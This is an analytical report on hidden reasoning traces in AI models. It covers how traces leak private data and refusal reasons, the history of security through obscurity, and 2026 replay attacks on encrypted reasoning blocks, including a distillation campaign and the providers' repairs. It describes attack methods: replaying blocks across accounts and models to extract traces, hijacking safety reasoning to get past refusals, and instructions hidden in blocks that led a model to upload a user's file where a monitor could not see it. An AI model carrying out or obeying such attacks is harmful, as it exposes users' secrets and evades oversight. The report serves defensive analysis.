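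An attacker who reads the trace can see which feature of a request caused the refusal, change that feature and try again. The trace is also informative when an attack succeeds. Zhou and colleagues found that when disguised requests worked on R1, some traces mentioned the danger before the model complied anyway, some treated the disguise as real, and some never mentioned safety. A developer could use the same information to decide what to fix.

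The experiment does not show how much this helps an attacker, because it used a fixed set of disguised requests and nobody revised them after reading a trace. The requests succeeded in 73.9 percent of attempts against R1 and 56.6 percent against o3-mini, whose traces OpenAI hides. Hiding the traces probably does not explain that gap, because o3-mini was also much safer when requests were not disguised. It refrained from deceiving its target in 95 percent of simulated phishing conversations, while R1 did so in none. Better safety training would explain both results. A direct test would give two groups of attackers the same model and the same number of attempts, but let only one group read the traces.

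Attackers can exploit a model's safety reasoning even when the raw trace is hidden. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 attack by Kuo and colleagues that hijacks this reasoning to get past refusals. Its targets included o1 and o3, which hide their raw traces, as well as DeepSeek-R1.

### Private data and hidden instructions

Companies often give models confidential material, such as customer records or instructions that users are not supposed to see. A model that needs some of this material tends to write it in its trace, even when told not to.

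In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning traces expose private data, using 20 fictional people, each described by 26 facts such as age and health conditions. The model had to decide whether to share a given fact in situations such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. The researchers instructed it to write a placeholder in the trace instead of the fact. The eight reasoning models in this test, all open, still included private data in 19 to 78 percent of their traces, with DeepSeek-R1 at 49 percent. R1 used a placeholder in about 5 percent of its traces, and the other seven did so in roughly 1 percent or fewer.

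Green and colleagues examined 100 leaking traces and classed about three-quarters of the leaks as plain recollection. When asked about someone's age, for example, the model wrote down the age and then considered whether to share it.

When the researchers extended three models' reasoning traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score for the models' answers improved by about 10 points, but private data appeared in the traces about 12 points more often. A company that tests only the answers could conclude that its system now protects private data better and miss the increased exposure in the traces.

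Newer models differ widely in how often their traces reveal data that their answers withhold. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested the open models Apertus 1.5, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. Each model played an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or tax office. Its instructions contained the records of three fictional people, one of whom had logged in, and told it to disclose nothing to that person about the other two. Protected data appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, depending on the model.

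The smaller Qwen3 model leaked records in 55 percent of its answers without reasoning and 42 percent with it, but with reasoning on, it exposed records in 65 percent of replies when the traces were counted too. The larger Gemma 4 model exposed them in only 3 percent, so a model can reason without leaking this often. But when the question required working something out from the record, such as an age difference, the Gemma 4 models still restated the record in more than 60 percent of cases. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference to any of them.

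Summaries of traces can also leak secrets. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios in which the model is allowed to reveal a secret only to a user who gives the right password. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never revealed the secret or the password in its answers to users who lacked the password, but the summaries of its traces often contained the password.

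Data can still leak when all reasoning text is withheld. Green and colleagues found that models continued reasoning in their answers in about 6 percent of cases on average. They also showed that a simple attack could make a model repeat its trace. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one private fact that the same kind of attack on the model's instructions did not reveal.

Even a refusal can reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, the larger Qwen3 model refused to answer for 75 percent of the people who had one and 25 percent of those who did not. If half the people in the records have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a particular person has one from 50 to 75 percent, even if the attacker sees none of the trace.

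### Who can find the leaks?

Visible traces also let defenders find these problems. Green and colleagues studied only open models, partly because many closed ones do not provide raw traces. Sam and colleagues could catch Gemini repeating passwords only because Google showed them summaries of its reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) collects 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces from open models and labels each of their 56,931 sentences, so researchers can see where the reasoning turns harmful and test whether a detector flags it. Outsiders cannot build such a collection for a closed model unless the provider helps or its protection of the traces fails.

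A provider can find harmful detail in its own hidden traces without the public's help, but its customers cannot inspect those traces. A hospital that uses a closed model, for example, cannot check whether the traces repeat patients' records or remove sensitive data from an encrypted reasoning block before sharing a log. Panfilov and colleagues found credentials in blocks that developers had published, as a later section describes.

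These benefits do not require showing every trace to every user. A hospital could test a model with fictional records and read the traces, then hide traces from patients, much as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss. Vetted safety researchers could study harmful traces. Publishing every trace would let more people look for faults, but it would also give attackers any harmful detail immediately, while fixing the model could take months of retraining.

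### Which leaks can developers fix without hiding traces?

Private data is the easiest to protect, because the model often does not need it. Ordinary software can check who the user is and give the model only the records that person may see. Sam and colleagues recommend such checks outside the model. If the other patients' records never reach the model, its trace cannot repeat them.

That does not work for a personal assistant that needs its user's medical history to book a doctor's appointment but should not pass it to a travel website. Training can help in this case. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to follow instructions about how to write their traces, such as using bullet points or a particular style of reasoning. None of the training examples concerned privacy, but the researchers expected that a model that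 had learned to follow instructions about its trace would also follow an instruction not to reveal a secret there.

This mostly worked. On the password scenarios, the privacy score for the largest Qwen3 model's traces rose from 12 to 90 out of 100. Training models to follow instructions in their traces made them worse at following instructions in their answers, so the researchers used one small add-on to the model's weights for the trace and another for the answer. The same Qwen3 model did much worse on difficult problems, with its accuracy in mathematics falling from 45 to 28 percent. Puerto and colleagues think a larger training set could reduce the loss, but their results do not show this.

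A provider can also remove private data from the trace after the model has written it. When Green and colleagues replaced private facts with placeholders before the models answered, usefulness fell by 8 points on average, while privacy rose by 3 points. A provider could avoid that loss by editing only the copy the user sees, if its filter could find the data reliably.

Ahrend and colleagues tested filters for removing personal data from the reasoning of six models, and none worked well on all six. They scored each filter on a scale where 1 is perfect and missing a credit card number counts for more than missing a name. Claude Opus, used as a filter, scored 0.998 on Llama's output but 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. The best score on R1 was 0.637, from simple pattern matching. The researchers obtained the reasoning by asking models to explain their steps, so the scores may differ for traces that models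 write on their own.

Filters for harmful detail have a similar weakness. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on prompts, along with traces and answers from Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, including versions modified to stop refusing. Fourteen did best on prompts and worst on traces. On a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, the best filter for traces scored 84 out of 100 on traces, 86 on answers and 88 on prompts. But when it had to quote the passage that made a trace unsafe, it scored only 15 out of 100 for overlap with the reference passages. That low score may partly reflect disagreement about how much text to quote. Still, it would be safer for a provider to withhold a suspicious trace than to try to cut out the harmful part.

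This suggests that providers could withhold traces only when the model refuses or a filter flags the prompt, trace or answer, instead of hiding every trace. The refusal rule would have caught the trace about the United Nations' networks without any filter. Only a filter could have caught the Claude Opus 4.8 trace, because the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. The policy would miss some harmful traces, but it would let providers show the traces for most ordinary requests.

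The reasons for a refusal are the hardest part to remove from a trace, because the model uses them to reach its decision. A provider can leave some decisions to a separate program that screens requests, and that program's rules need not appear in the trace. When the model itself decides whether to refuse, the provider can keep the model's reasons from an attacker only by hiding the trace. Even then, an attacker can learn some of the same rules more slowly by sending many versions of a request and noting which ones the model refuses.

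## When does security engineering accept secrecy as a defence?

Security engineers have argued since the 1850s about whether a secret that only slows an attacker down is worth keeping. Many warn against security through obscurity, or relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. They still expect people to protect passwords, encryption keys and medical records, so the warning applies only to some secrets. Whether it applies to a hidden reasoning trace depends on what kind of secret the trace is.

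### From locks to ciphers

The British public first became fascinated by lock-picking contests at the Great Exhibition of 1851, and Alfred Charles Hobbs was the most celebrated contestant. According to Churchill's *Spectacles of Security*, Hobbs had come to Britain to represent an American lock-maker, so he stood to gain by showing British locks were weak.

Hobbs and Dodd defended public discussion of these weaknesses in their 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. Some people thought it would teach burglars their trade, but Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them, and that honest owners needed the information more. The preface adds that exposing a defect gives inventors a reason to fix it. Before publication, the publisher asked two leading lock-makers, Bramah and Chubb, what they had improved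 since the Exhibition, and the book includes their replies.

A passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* gives the opposing view that, although the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained Hobbs's method almost twenty years earlier, fortunately few people knew it until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England. Both sides had a point, because a diligent burglar could have looked the method up, but the contests brought it to burglars who never would have.

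The Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs gave the argument against relying on secrecy its lasting form in 1883, when he set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the codebooks, tables and machines, while the key would stay secret. An army that wants many officers to write in cipher has to distribute many copies of its codebook, and the enemy might capture one in any engagement. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

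Kerckhoffs's third requirement includes the ability to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this clause (*(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*). Changing the key limits the damage if it is stolen, because the army can choose another. Petitcolas (2023) concludes from the two requirements that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace (*Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

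Kerckhoffs also answered an objection that bears on reasoning traces. Some experts argued that most military orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay sensitive much longer, and that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message written with the same key.

### Why a key makes a better secret than a design

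In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, for two reasons. First, an enemy who is unsure which cipher a message uses can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. If there are three candidates, hiding the choice at most triples the number of possibilities, whereas adding two bits to the key quadruples it. Second, the assumption is, in Shannon's words, "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

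In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea to computers and called it "open design". In a passage quoted in *Friday Star Wars* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005), they argue that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than the design. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it themselves. The US standards agency NIST still included the principle in its 2008 *Guide to General Server Security*, which tells organisations not to let security depend on a secret implementation.

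Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two practical reasons to rely on secret keys rather than a secret design. An organisation can use different keys in different places, which limits the harm from losing one, but it cannot easily vary its whole design. It can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess a random key, whereas nobody can calculate how long it would take to guess a design.

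Some things cannot be protected with a key. A navy cannot encrypt a troopship, for example, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. On this view, the military breaks Kerckhoffs's rule mainly because it has no alternative.

### When openness makes no difference

Hobbs and Dodd believed that publicity helps owners more than burglars. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson, describes conditions under which it helps both equally. The paper uses a theorem that Anderson first proved in 2002, which compares software whose source code (the text that programmers write) is public with software whose source code is hidden.

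Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so each further hour of testing achieves less. After t hours of testing and repair, the remaining flaws cause failures at a rate of roughly

E ≈ K/t

K depends on the software's initial quality, and a smaller K is better. A failure here means an attacker finds a flaw to exploit. If K is 1 and testers have worked for 10,000 hours, an attacker who can see the same code will need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw the testers missed.

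Now suppose the vendor hides the code, which makes flaws λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, and this example uses 5. If the testers had seen the code, an attacker who cannot see it would need 50,000 hours. But if the testers could not see it either, their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with the code. The flaws they left would take an attacker 2,000 hours to find with the code and five times as long without it, which is 10,000 hours again. In symbols:

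E ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

| Who can see the code | Testing achieved, in hours with the code | Hours an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nobody outside the programming team | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Attackers only, after a leak | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The vendor does best when only its testers can see the code, but Anderson doubts that this advantage lasts. A vendor may have dozens of paid testers, while tens of thousands of outsiders try an early release without the code. He argues that the outsiders' combined effort soon outweighs the insiders' work, even if bugs are 100 times harder to find without the code (λ = 100).

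### What upsets the balance

Anderson's result holds if a system has many independent flaws, if people find them at random, and if the vendor repairs each one immediately. He does not think real systems meet these conditions, and the main ways he says they fall short are listed below.

| Condition | Effect | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow repairs | Attackers can use a published flaw until the vendor fixes it and customers install the fix | Secrecy until the repair |
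| Many rare flaws | An attacker needs only one flaw, and a defender is unlikely to find the same one first | Secrecy |
| Cost of repairs | Open testing finds more flaws early, and the vendor has to pay to fix them | Secrecy |
| Related flaws | One discovery quickly leads to others | Either |
| Hostile testers | People who want to break a system often find more than evaluators whom the vendor pays | Outside testing |
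| Quality of the original work | Programmers may take more care if others will read their code | Openness |
| The vendor's reputation | A vendor may keep quiet about a flaw until publicity forces a repair | Openness |

The condition about rare flaws can have a large effect. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker who needs only one flaw will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so there is about a 0.1 percent chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker finds. Anderson notes that this leads the security researcher Eric Rescorla to the disturbing argument that publishing and repairing flaws may do net harm, because it barely strengthens repaired systems and exposes unrepaired ones.

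Some evidence suggests that publishing software flaws can do harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets.

Secrecy can also leave weaknesses undiscovered for years, as happened with the devices that protect bank customers' PINs. Few people outside the payment industry looked at these devices for about 20 years. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the attacks, but it had also kept away outsiders who might have exposed the weaknesses earlier.

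A common compromise is to tell the vendor about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period. Anderson thinks vendors may do little without that deadline. One vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

### When attackers can try again

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Swire (2004) starts from the conflict between two slogans, "no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning "loose lips sink ships". He resolves it by asking how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

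| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Open source: disclose |
| Much help to attackers | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the benefit against the risk |

Whether security engineering accepts secrecy as a defence depends on how often attackers can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but survivors and witnesses will tell others where it is. The defender can recover some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, so that each attack resembles a first attack.

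Secrecy is useful for a hidden camera because a trespasser can walk past it without learning that it exists. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights the variable L in Swire's model, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack. When L is low, as with surveillance, secrecy remains useful even against repeated attacks.

Swire argues that mass-market software and firewalls resemble the pit, since attackers can easily test them as often as they like. In a mailing-list exchange with Aitel (2004), he allowed an exception for software that runs on someone else's system, where an attacker may not have continuous access.

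Closed AI models don't fit this exception well in practice, because a provider has to plan for attackers who try many times and learn from each attempt. The models run on the provider's servers, so the provider can limit requests and close accounts, but responses are cheap and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used thousands of accounts.

### Obscurity as an extra layer

A defence can be useful even if attackers will eventually overcome it. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, whose author helped popularise the slogan against it, argues that obscurity makes an attacker do more work. The attacker also has to probe the system to learn how it works, which gives the defender a chance to notice.

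The same essay calls a defence brittle if it depends mainly on a secret design or an undisclosed flaw. An attacker who learns the secret faces little other protection, and can exploit it for a long time by keeping quiet about it. The essay therefore recommends several layers of protection, so that the system can survive the discovery of a flaw until someone fixes it. NIST also recommends layered defences, and says that breaking a system should cost an attacker more than they would gain.

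A provider can test any secret by assuming the attacker already knows it and checking whether the remaining defences are adequate. If they are, the secrecy adds a layer of protection for little effort. Otherwise, the provider is relying on obscurity.

### What kind of secret is a trace?

A provider that hides its traces may be protecting several things at once.

| Secret | What it is | What the provider can do after a leak | Obscurity in the classical sense? |
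|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the traces | Data | Stop further leaks, but not recover copies | No |
| Encryption key | Key | Use a new key for later traces | No |
| Refusal rules | Part of how a safeguard works | Retrain the model or change its filters | Yes |
| How the provider protects the traces | Design | Repair or redesign the mechanism | Yes |

The text of a trace corresponds to the message that Kerckhoffs's general wants to send, which the system exists to keep from the enemy, and not to the system's design or key. NIST's guide warns against depending on a secret implementation, but it also names confidentiality, which means protecting information from unauthorised parties, as one of the three objectives of security. A hospital that restricts access to patients' records is not practising security through obscurity, and neither is a provider that keeps strangers from reading a trace containing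 those records.

Critics of hidden traces therefore cannot rely on the slogan alone. But confidentiality alone does not justify hiding traces from customers or regulators. Someone must first decide who is authorised to read them, and the security principles only cover how to enforce that decision.

Traces are also harder to protect than keys in that replacing them after a leak does not help. A provider can replace a leaked key, although an attacker who has saved old encrypted reasoning blocks may be able to read those. This is the danger Kerckhoffs saw in using one key for many messages. After a trace leaks, the provider cannot make people forget a medical record it contained, or erase what a student model has learned from it.

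A single leaked trace can expose a patient or give an attacker a harmful detail, so preventing the first leak is important. A competitor, however, needs thousands of traces, so a provider that notices the extraction early can still prevent most of the loss. The traces also lose commercial value as better models appear. The argument Kerckhoffs rejected, that a cipher only needs to hold for as long as the message matters, therefore has some merit for competitive secrets.

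Commercial value should be assessed separately from security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes an organisation's wish to protect its systems from its wish to beat its competitors. Anderson's theorem is about flaws that testers can find and repair, but distillation requires no such flaw because the competitor wants the text itself. More public testing would not make a published trace less useful for training. Swire's 2001 paper gives a reason to be cautious about the provider's own judgment, since companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is best for society.

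### How the tests apply

Anderson's argument is relevant to reasoning traces because visible traces make some of a model's faults easier to find, for both testers and attackers. No one has measured λ for traces, but at least one of his conditions, immediate repair, clearly fails because retraining a model is too slow. That favours showing traces to testers but not to attackers, which is the aim of vetted access.

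Anderson's doubt about that arrangement applies less strongly to traces than to source code. A provider can have software read every trace, so outsiders would not necessarily do far more of the testing. But the provider chooses what its software looks for, and it may prefer not to publicise embarrassing faults. Outside testers with their own motives would partly correct this.

Refusal rules are more like Swire's pit. Attackers can learn them by trial and error even if the provider hides the trace, and then share the results. The provider also has no obvious way to follow Kerckhoffs's principle fully, because a model's trained refusals do not depend on a random key that could be kept secret while everything else is published. In this respect the provider is in the same position as the navy with its troopship. It can still test the model against people who know the rules and add filters that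 work independently of the model's judgment, so that secrecy about the rules is an extra layer of defence.

A monitor that looks for misuse is more like a hidden camera. If it records suspicious requests without reacting, an attacker learns little about what triggers it, and the provider has good reason to keep the details secret. A visible reaction reveals some of what triggers it, as OpenAI's warnings to o1 users did in 2024. The provider has to weigh stopping an attacker immediately against what the attacker will learn from being stopped.

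The classical case for openness applies best to the mechanism that protects the traces. Encryption has a replaceable key, so a provider can document how it creates and checks encrypted reasoning blocks without revealing any trace. Outside experts can then look for mistakes. The provider can fix many of them on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, which shortens the period when publication mainly helps attackers. Publication can also warn other providers. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes a 2026 attack that worked against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without the key, because their systems accepted encrypted blocks outside the conversations that had produced them.

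## Has hiding the traces worked?

Hiding reasoning traces kept them from ordinary customers, but for part of 2026 people who made a serious effort could still get them. Researchers recovered hidden traces from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI caught thousands of accounts trying to extract traces from its own models. The weakness was that the providers' systems accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from the wrong customer or in the wrong conversation. Nobody broke the encryption itself. The researchers reported their attacks, which then stopped working, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures showing much less extraction.

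### Why customers store text they cannot read

The safest way to hide a trace would be never to send it. However, the model may need it again for the customer's next request, and many API services don't store conversations between requests.

A provider could store the trace on its own servers and give the customer a reference number to send back. That takes storage and conflicts with zero data retention, under which the provider promises to keep nothing from a customer's requests. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) explains that encrypted blocks let a provider keep this promise, since the customer stores the trace and the provider only has to keep the key. It compares the blocks to encrypted web cookies, which a browser stores but cannot read, and sends back to the website on the next visit.

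### What authenticated encryption guarantees

By July 2026 no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption, so outsiders worked out the design by experimenting with the blocks. The blocks behave like a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data. It takes the trace, a secret key K, a number N that should be different for every block, and some readable labels A. It produces the scrambled text C and a short code T, called the tag:

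Encrypt(K, N, A, trace) = C, T

To open the block, the provider recomputes the tag from K, N, A and C. If the result equals T, the provider recovers the trace. Otherwise it rejects the block.

Without the key, a customer cannot read the trace. The customer also cannot change the scrambled text or the labels, because the tag would no longer match. Preventing changes matters because a model treats a block's contents as its own earlier reasoning, so a customer who could rewrite them could steer the model.

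The tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block came back from the original conversation. If the woman with the 17:30 meeting publishes a log of her conversation, including the block, a stranger can copy the block into his own request, and the tag will still match because the block hasn't been altered. Security engineers call this a replay attack.

A provider can prevent replay by putting the block's origin in the labels. If A includes the woman's account number and the stranger submits the block, the provider's software will recompute the tag with the stranger's number, and the check will fail. Including more details of the origin in the labels further limits where the block will work.

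| What the labels tie the block to | Where the block still works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any conversation in any account |
| The account | Any conversation in the same account |
| The account and the conversation | The same conversation, even if the customer has rewritten earlier messages |
| The account, the conversation and its exact history | Only where the model produced it |

The provider can also tie a block to one model, so that its other models cannot read it.

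### Blocks that worked almost anywhere

The cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*) examined the blocks as a weekend hobby project and described the results on 29 May in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). He could not alter the protected parts of Anthropic's blocks or swap them between blocks, but he could change everything around them. He also showed that customers could reuse blocks out of order and in other conversations. He told the providers, but by his account they did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks".

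In early July, Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks also worked in other customers' accounts and often with other models from the same provider. Each provider appeared to use a single key for all its blocks. Any Gemini model in their tests could read any other's traces, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read those of all the earlier GPT models tested. Allowing this had practical benefits, since a customer could switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task, or shorten a long conversation, without losing the reasoning.

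It also meant that the traces of a provider's best protected model were only as secure as the least protected model that could read them. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but the cheaper models that could read the same blocks often lacked this training. An attacker did not need the key, because the provider's systems decrypted the block for whichever model received it.

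Other Claude models could read one another's blocks, but not Claude Fable 5's. Anthropic could therefore already restrict blocks to one model, and had done so for one of its most capable models.

The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so they compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, using 120 programming problems. The two closely matched for most problems, which suggests that the recovered traces were largely complete, though it cannot confirm every word. They estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720, so an AI company could easily have afforded to do this on a large scale.

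### What other people's blocks gave away

Developers often publish logs of an AI agent's work so that others can study or repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 traces from the blocks inside them. They had a model search the traces for private information, and it found 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to an online service, and 367 items of personal data. About 0.3 percent of the traces contained something private. Because a log holds many traces, the share of logs that leaked at least one item was higher, at 4.9 percent.

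These totals overstate the harm to real people, because some logs came from benchmarks that give the model a fictional person's passport and payment details. Logs from real users still yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

The researchers recovered 704 pieces of private information of all kinds from genuine users' traces. Of these, 640 also appeared in the visible chat, where a careful user could have found them. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted blocks. They may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing the log.

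When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a log, the model sometimes created new copies by listing them in its hidden trace. In one case, GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys it had to remove from a project before publication. The user would have seen a clean project and had no way of knowing that the hidden trace contained the keys.

The researchers now recommend deleting the blocks before publishing a log, which was the only reliable precaution. They expect private logs, which they did not examine, to contain more secrets than public ones. The providers' repairs give no evidence of whether someone else had already read a published block.

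An attacker could also use a block to deliver hidden instructions. The researchers planted such instructions in logs and had another model continue the work. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that adds a closing slide to a presentation, the program also uploaded the presentation to a server that stood in for an attacker's. Hiding the trace protected the attacker here, because the visible text contained no sign of the instruction and a monitor that saw only that text could not have found it.

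### Did Chinese models learn from Claude's traces?

Having real Claude traces also let Panfilov and colleagues look for signs of copying. They compared traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with those from two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. They also gave Kimi-K3 a short piece of Opus 4.8's reasoning as the start of its trace and let it write the rest.

One example question was about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. Kimi-K3 answered in its own style without the piece of Claude's reasoning, but after being given it, the model opened with the same heading as Opus 4.8, "Setting Up the Problem", and an almost identical sentence.

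This result is suggestive, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so some shift towards Claude's style would be normal. Kimi-K3's shift therefore needs to be compared with that of a model that has certainly never trained on Claude's output. Even an unusually large shift would not show that Moonshot had obtained hidden traces, because training on Claude's visible answers could teach a model the same headings and phrases. The similarity between Claude's traces and GLM-5.2's is limited as evidence for the same reason.

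The US government has alleged more directly that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi-K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). But Fable 5 was the Claude model whose blocks the others could not read, so this data may have consisted of ordinary answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds.

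### The July campaign against OpenAI

While the researchers were testing the flaw, someone else was exploiting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that tried to extract hidden reasoning from its models in July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Matthew Green publishes his findings |
| 1 July | Earliest activity that OpenAI later links to the campaign |
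| 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users |
| 28 July | OpenAI counts 15,000 suspicious users and says it has fully stopped the campaign |
| August | Panfilov and colleagues publish their attack, which no longer works |
| 30 September | OpenAI discloses the campaign |

The busiest two days averaged about four requests per user. A usage limit on each account would hardly have affected the campaign, and OpenAI had to recognise a pattern across thousands of accounts.

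日本時事新聞 points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. If most did, those two days alone could have produced about as many traces as the 10,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues used to improve their student models. If few did, the operators may have gained little from a month's work.

OpenAI called the method "novel", according to Johnson. Green had described the underlying weakness a month before the first activity that OpenAI noticed. The operators may have learned of it from him or found it themselves, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows which. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and it shared information about the campaign with the Frontier Model Forum.

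OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. The attribution may be correct, but OpenAI published no evidence for it and told Johnson that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". When Anthropic accused Moonshot of distillation in February, it gave its grounds, saying that data attached to the requests had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

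### How the providers repaired the flaw

The repairs combine stricter rules for encrypted blocks with better detection of people trying to misuse them. Details of OpenAI's repairs come mainly from 日本時事新聞, and details of Anthropic's come from *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 on a Chinese financial news site.

| Repair | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tie blocks to the conversation | GPT-6.2 discards reasoning that follows a changed message | Accounts opened after 31 August cannot edit the history with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
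| Separate the models | Older, less protected models cannot read newer models' reasoning | Older models cannot read newer models' reasoning |
| Screen the text | Checks requests, answers and the values that a model sends to outside tools | Checks for extraction attempts in two stages |
| Close accounts | Thousands to tens of thousands a week | Tens of thousands, some within two hours of an attack |

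In addition, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning from Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. These changes closely follow the recommendations of Panfilov and colleagues, who also suggested storing traces on the provider's servers. The rule about editing history covers only new Anthropic accounts, so a distiller that already holds older accounts faces fewer restrictions. Anthropic probably exempted older accounts to avoid disrupting established customers, whose software may change earlier messages for legitimate reasons.

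Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The company says its defences have cost it meaningful revenue because distillers bought trillions of tokens. A provider that does nothing keeps that income, at least until a competitor releases a model distilled from the provider's.

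### How much less can attackers extract?

OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The models had only the information available to an outside user, and adapted to the target's responses. In some attacks they tried to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer, and in others the reasoning for the current question. The table gives the average success rates OpenAI published on 20 November, and adds the number of attempts an attacker would need to collect 10,000 traces if each success produced one.

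| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (%) | Attempts for 10,000 traces, before | Attempts for 10,000 traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0 | 0.2 | About 18,500 | 5 million |
| Reasoning for the current question | 22.9 | 0.9 | About 43,700 | 1.1 million |

The starting rates are surprisingly high. More than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning still succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, weeks after it stopped the July campaign. Stopping the campaign was evidently not enough to protect the next model.

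The improvement is large, but OpenAI measured it itself and changed both the model and the defences between the two tests, so the figures cannot show how much each change contributed. They are also averages over six attackers, and the weakest and strongest may have differed widely. A real attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it, and would then need far fewer attempts than the table suggests.

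Even a low success rate can produce a useful amount of data if nobody stops the attack. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February. At a 0.9 percent success rate, a campaign with that many requests would collect 144,000 traces, so OpenAI also has to find and close attackers' accounts.

Anthropic measured something closer to the actual harm, which is how much data distillers harvest. On 12 October it estimated that its defences had cut this by 90 to 99 percent, and described this as early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that the company was counting reasoning tokens. The range is wide, as distillers would still get between a hundredth and a tenth of what they did before.

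Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers have switched to a method it misses, its figures will show a fall even though their extraction continues. The estimate covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞, but customers can also use Claude through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon's.

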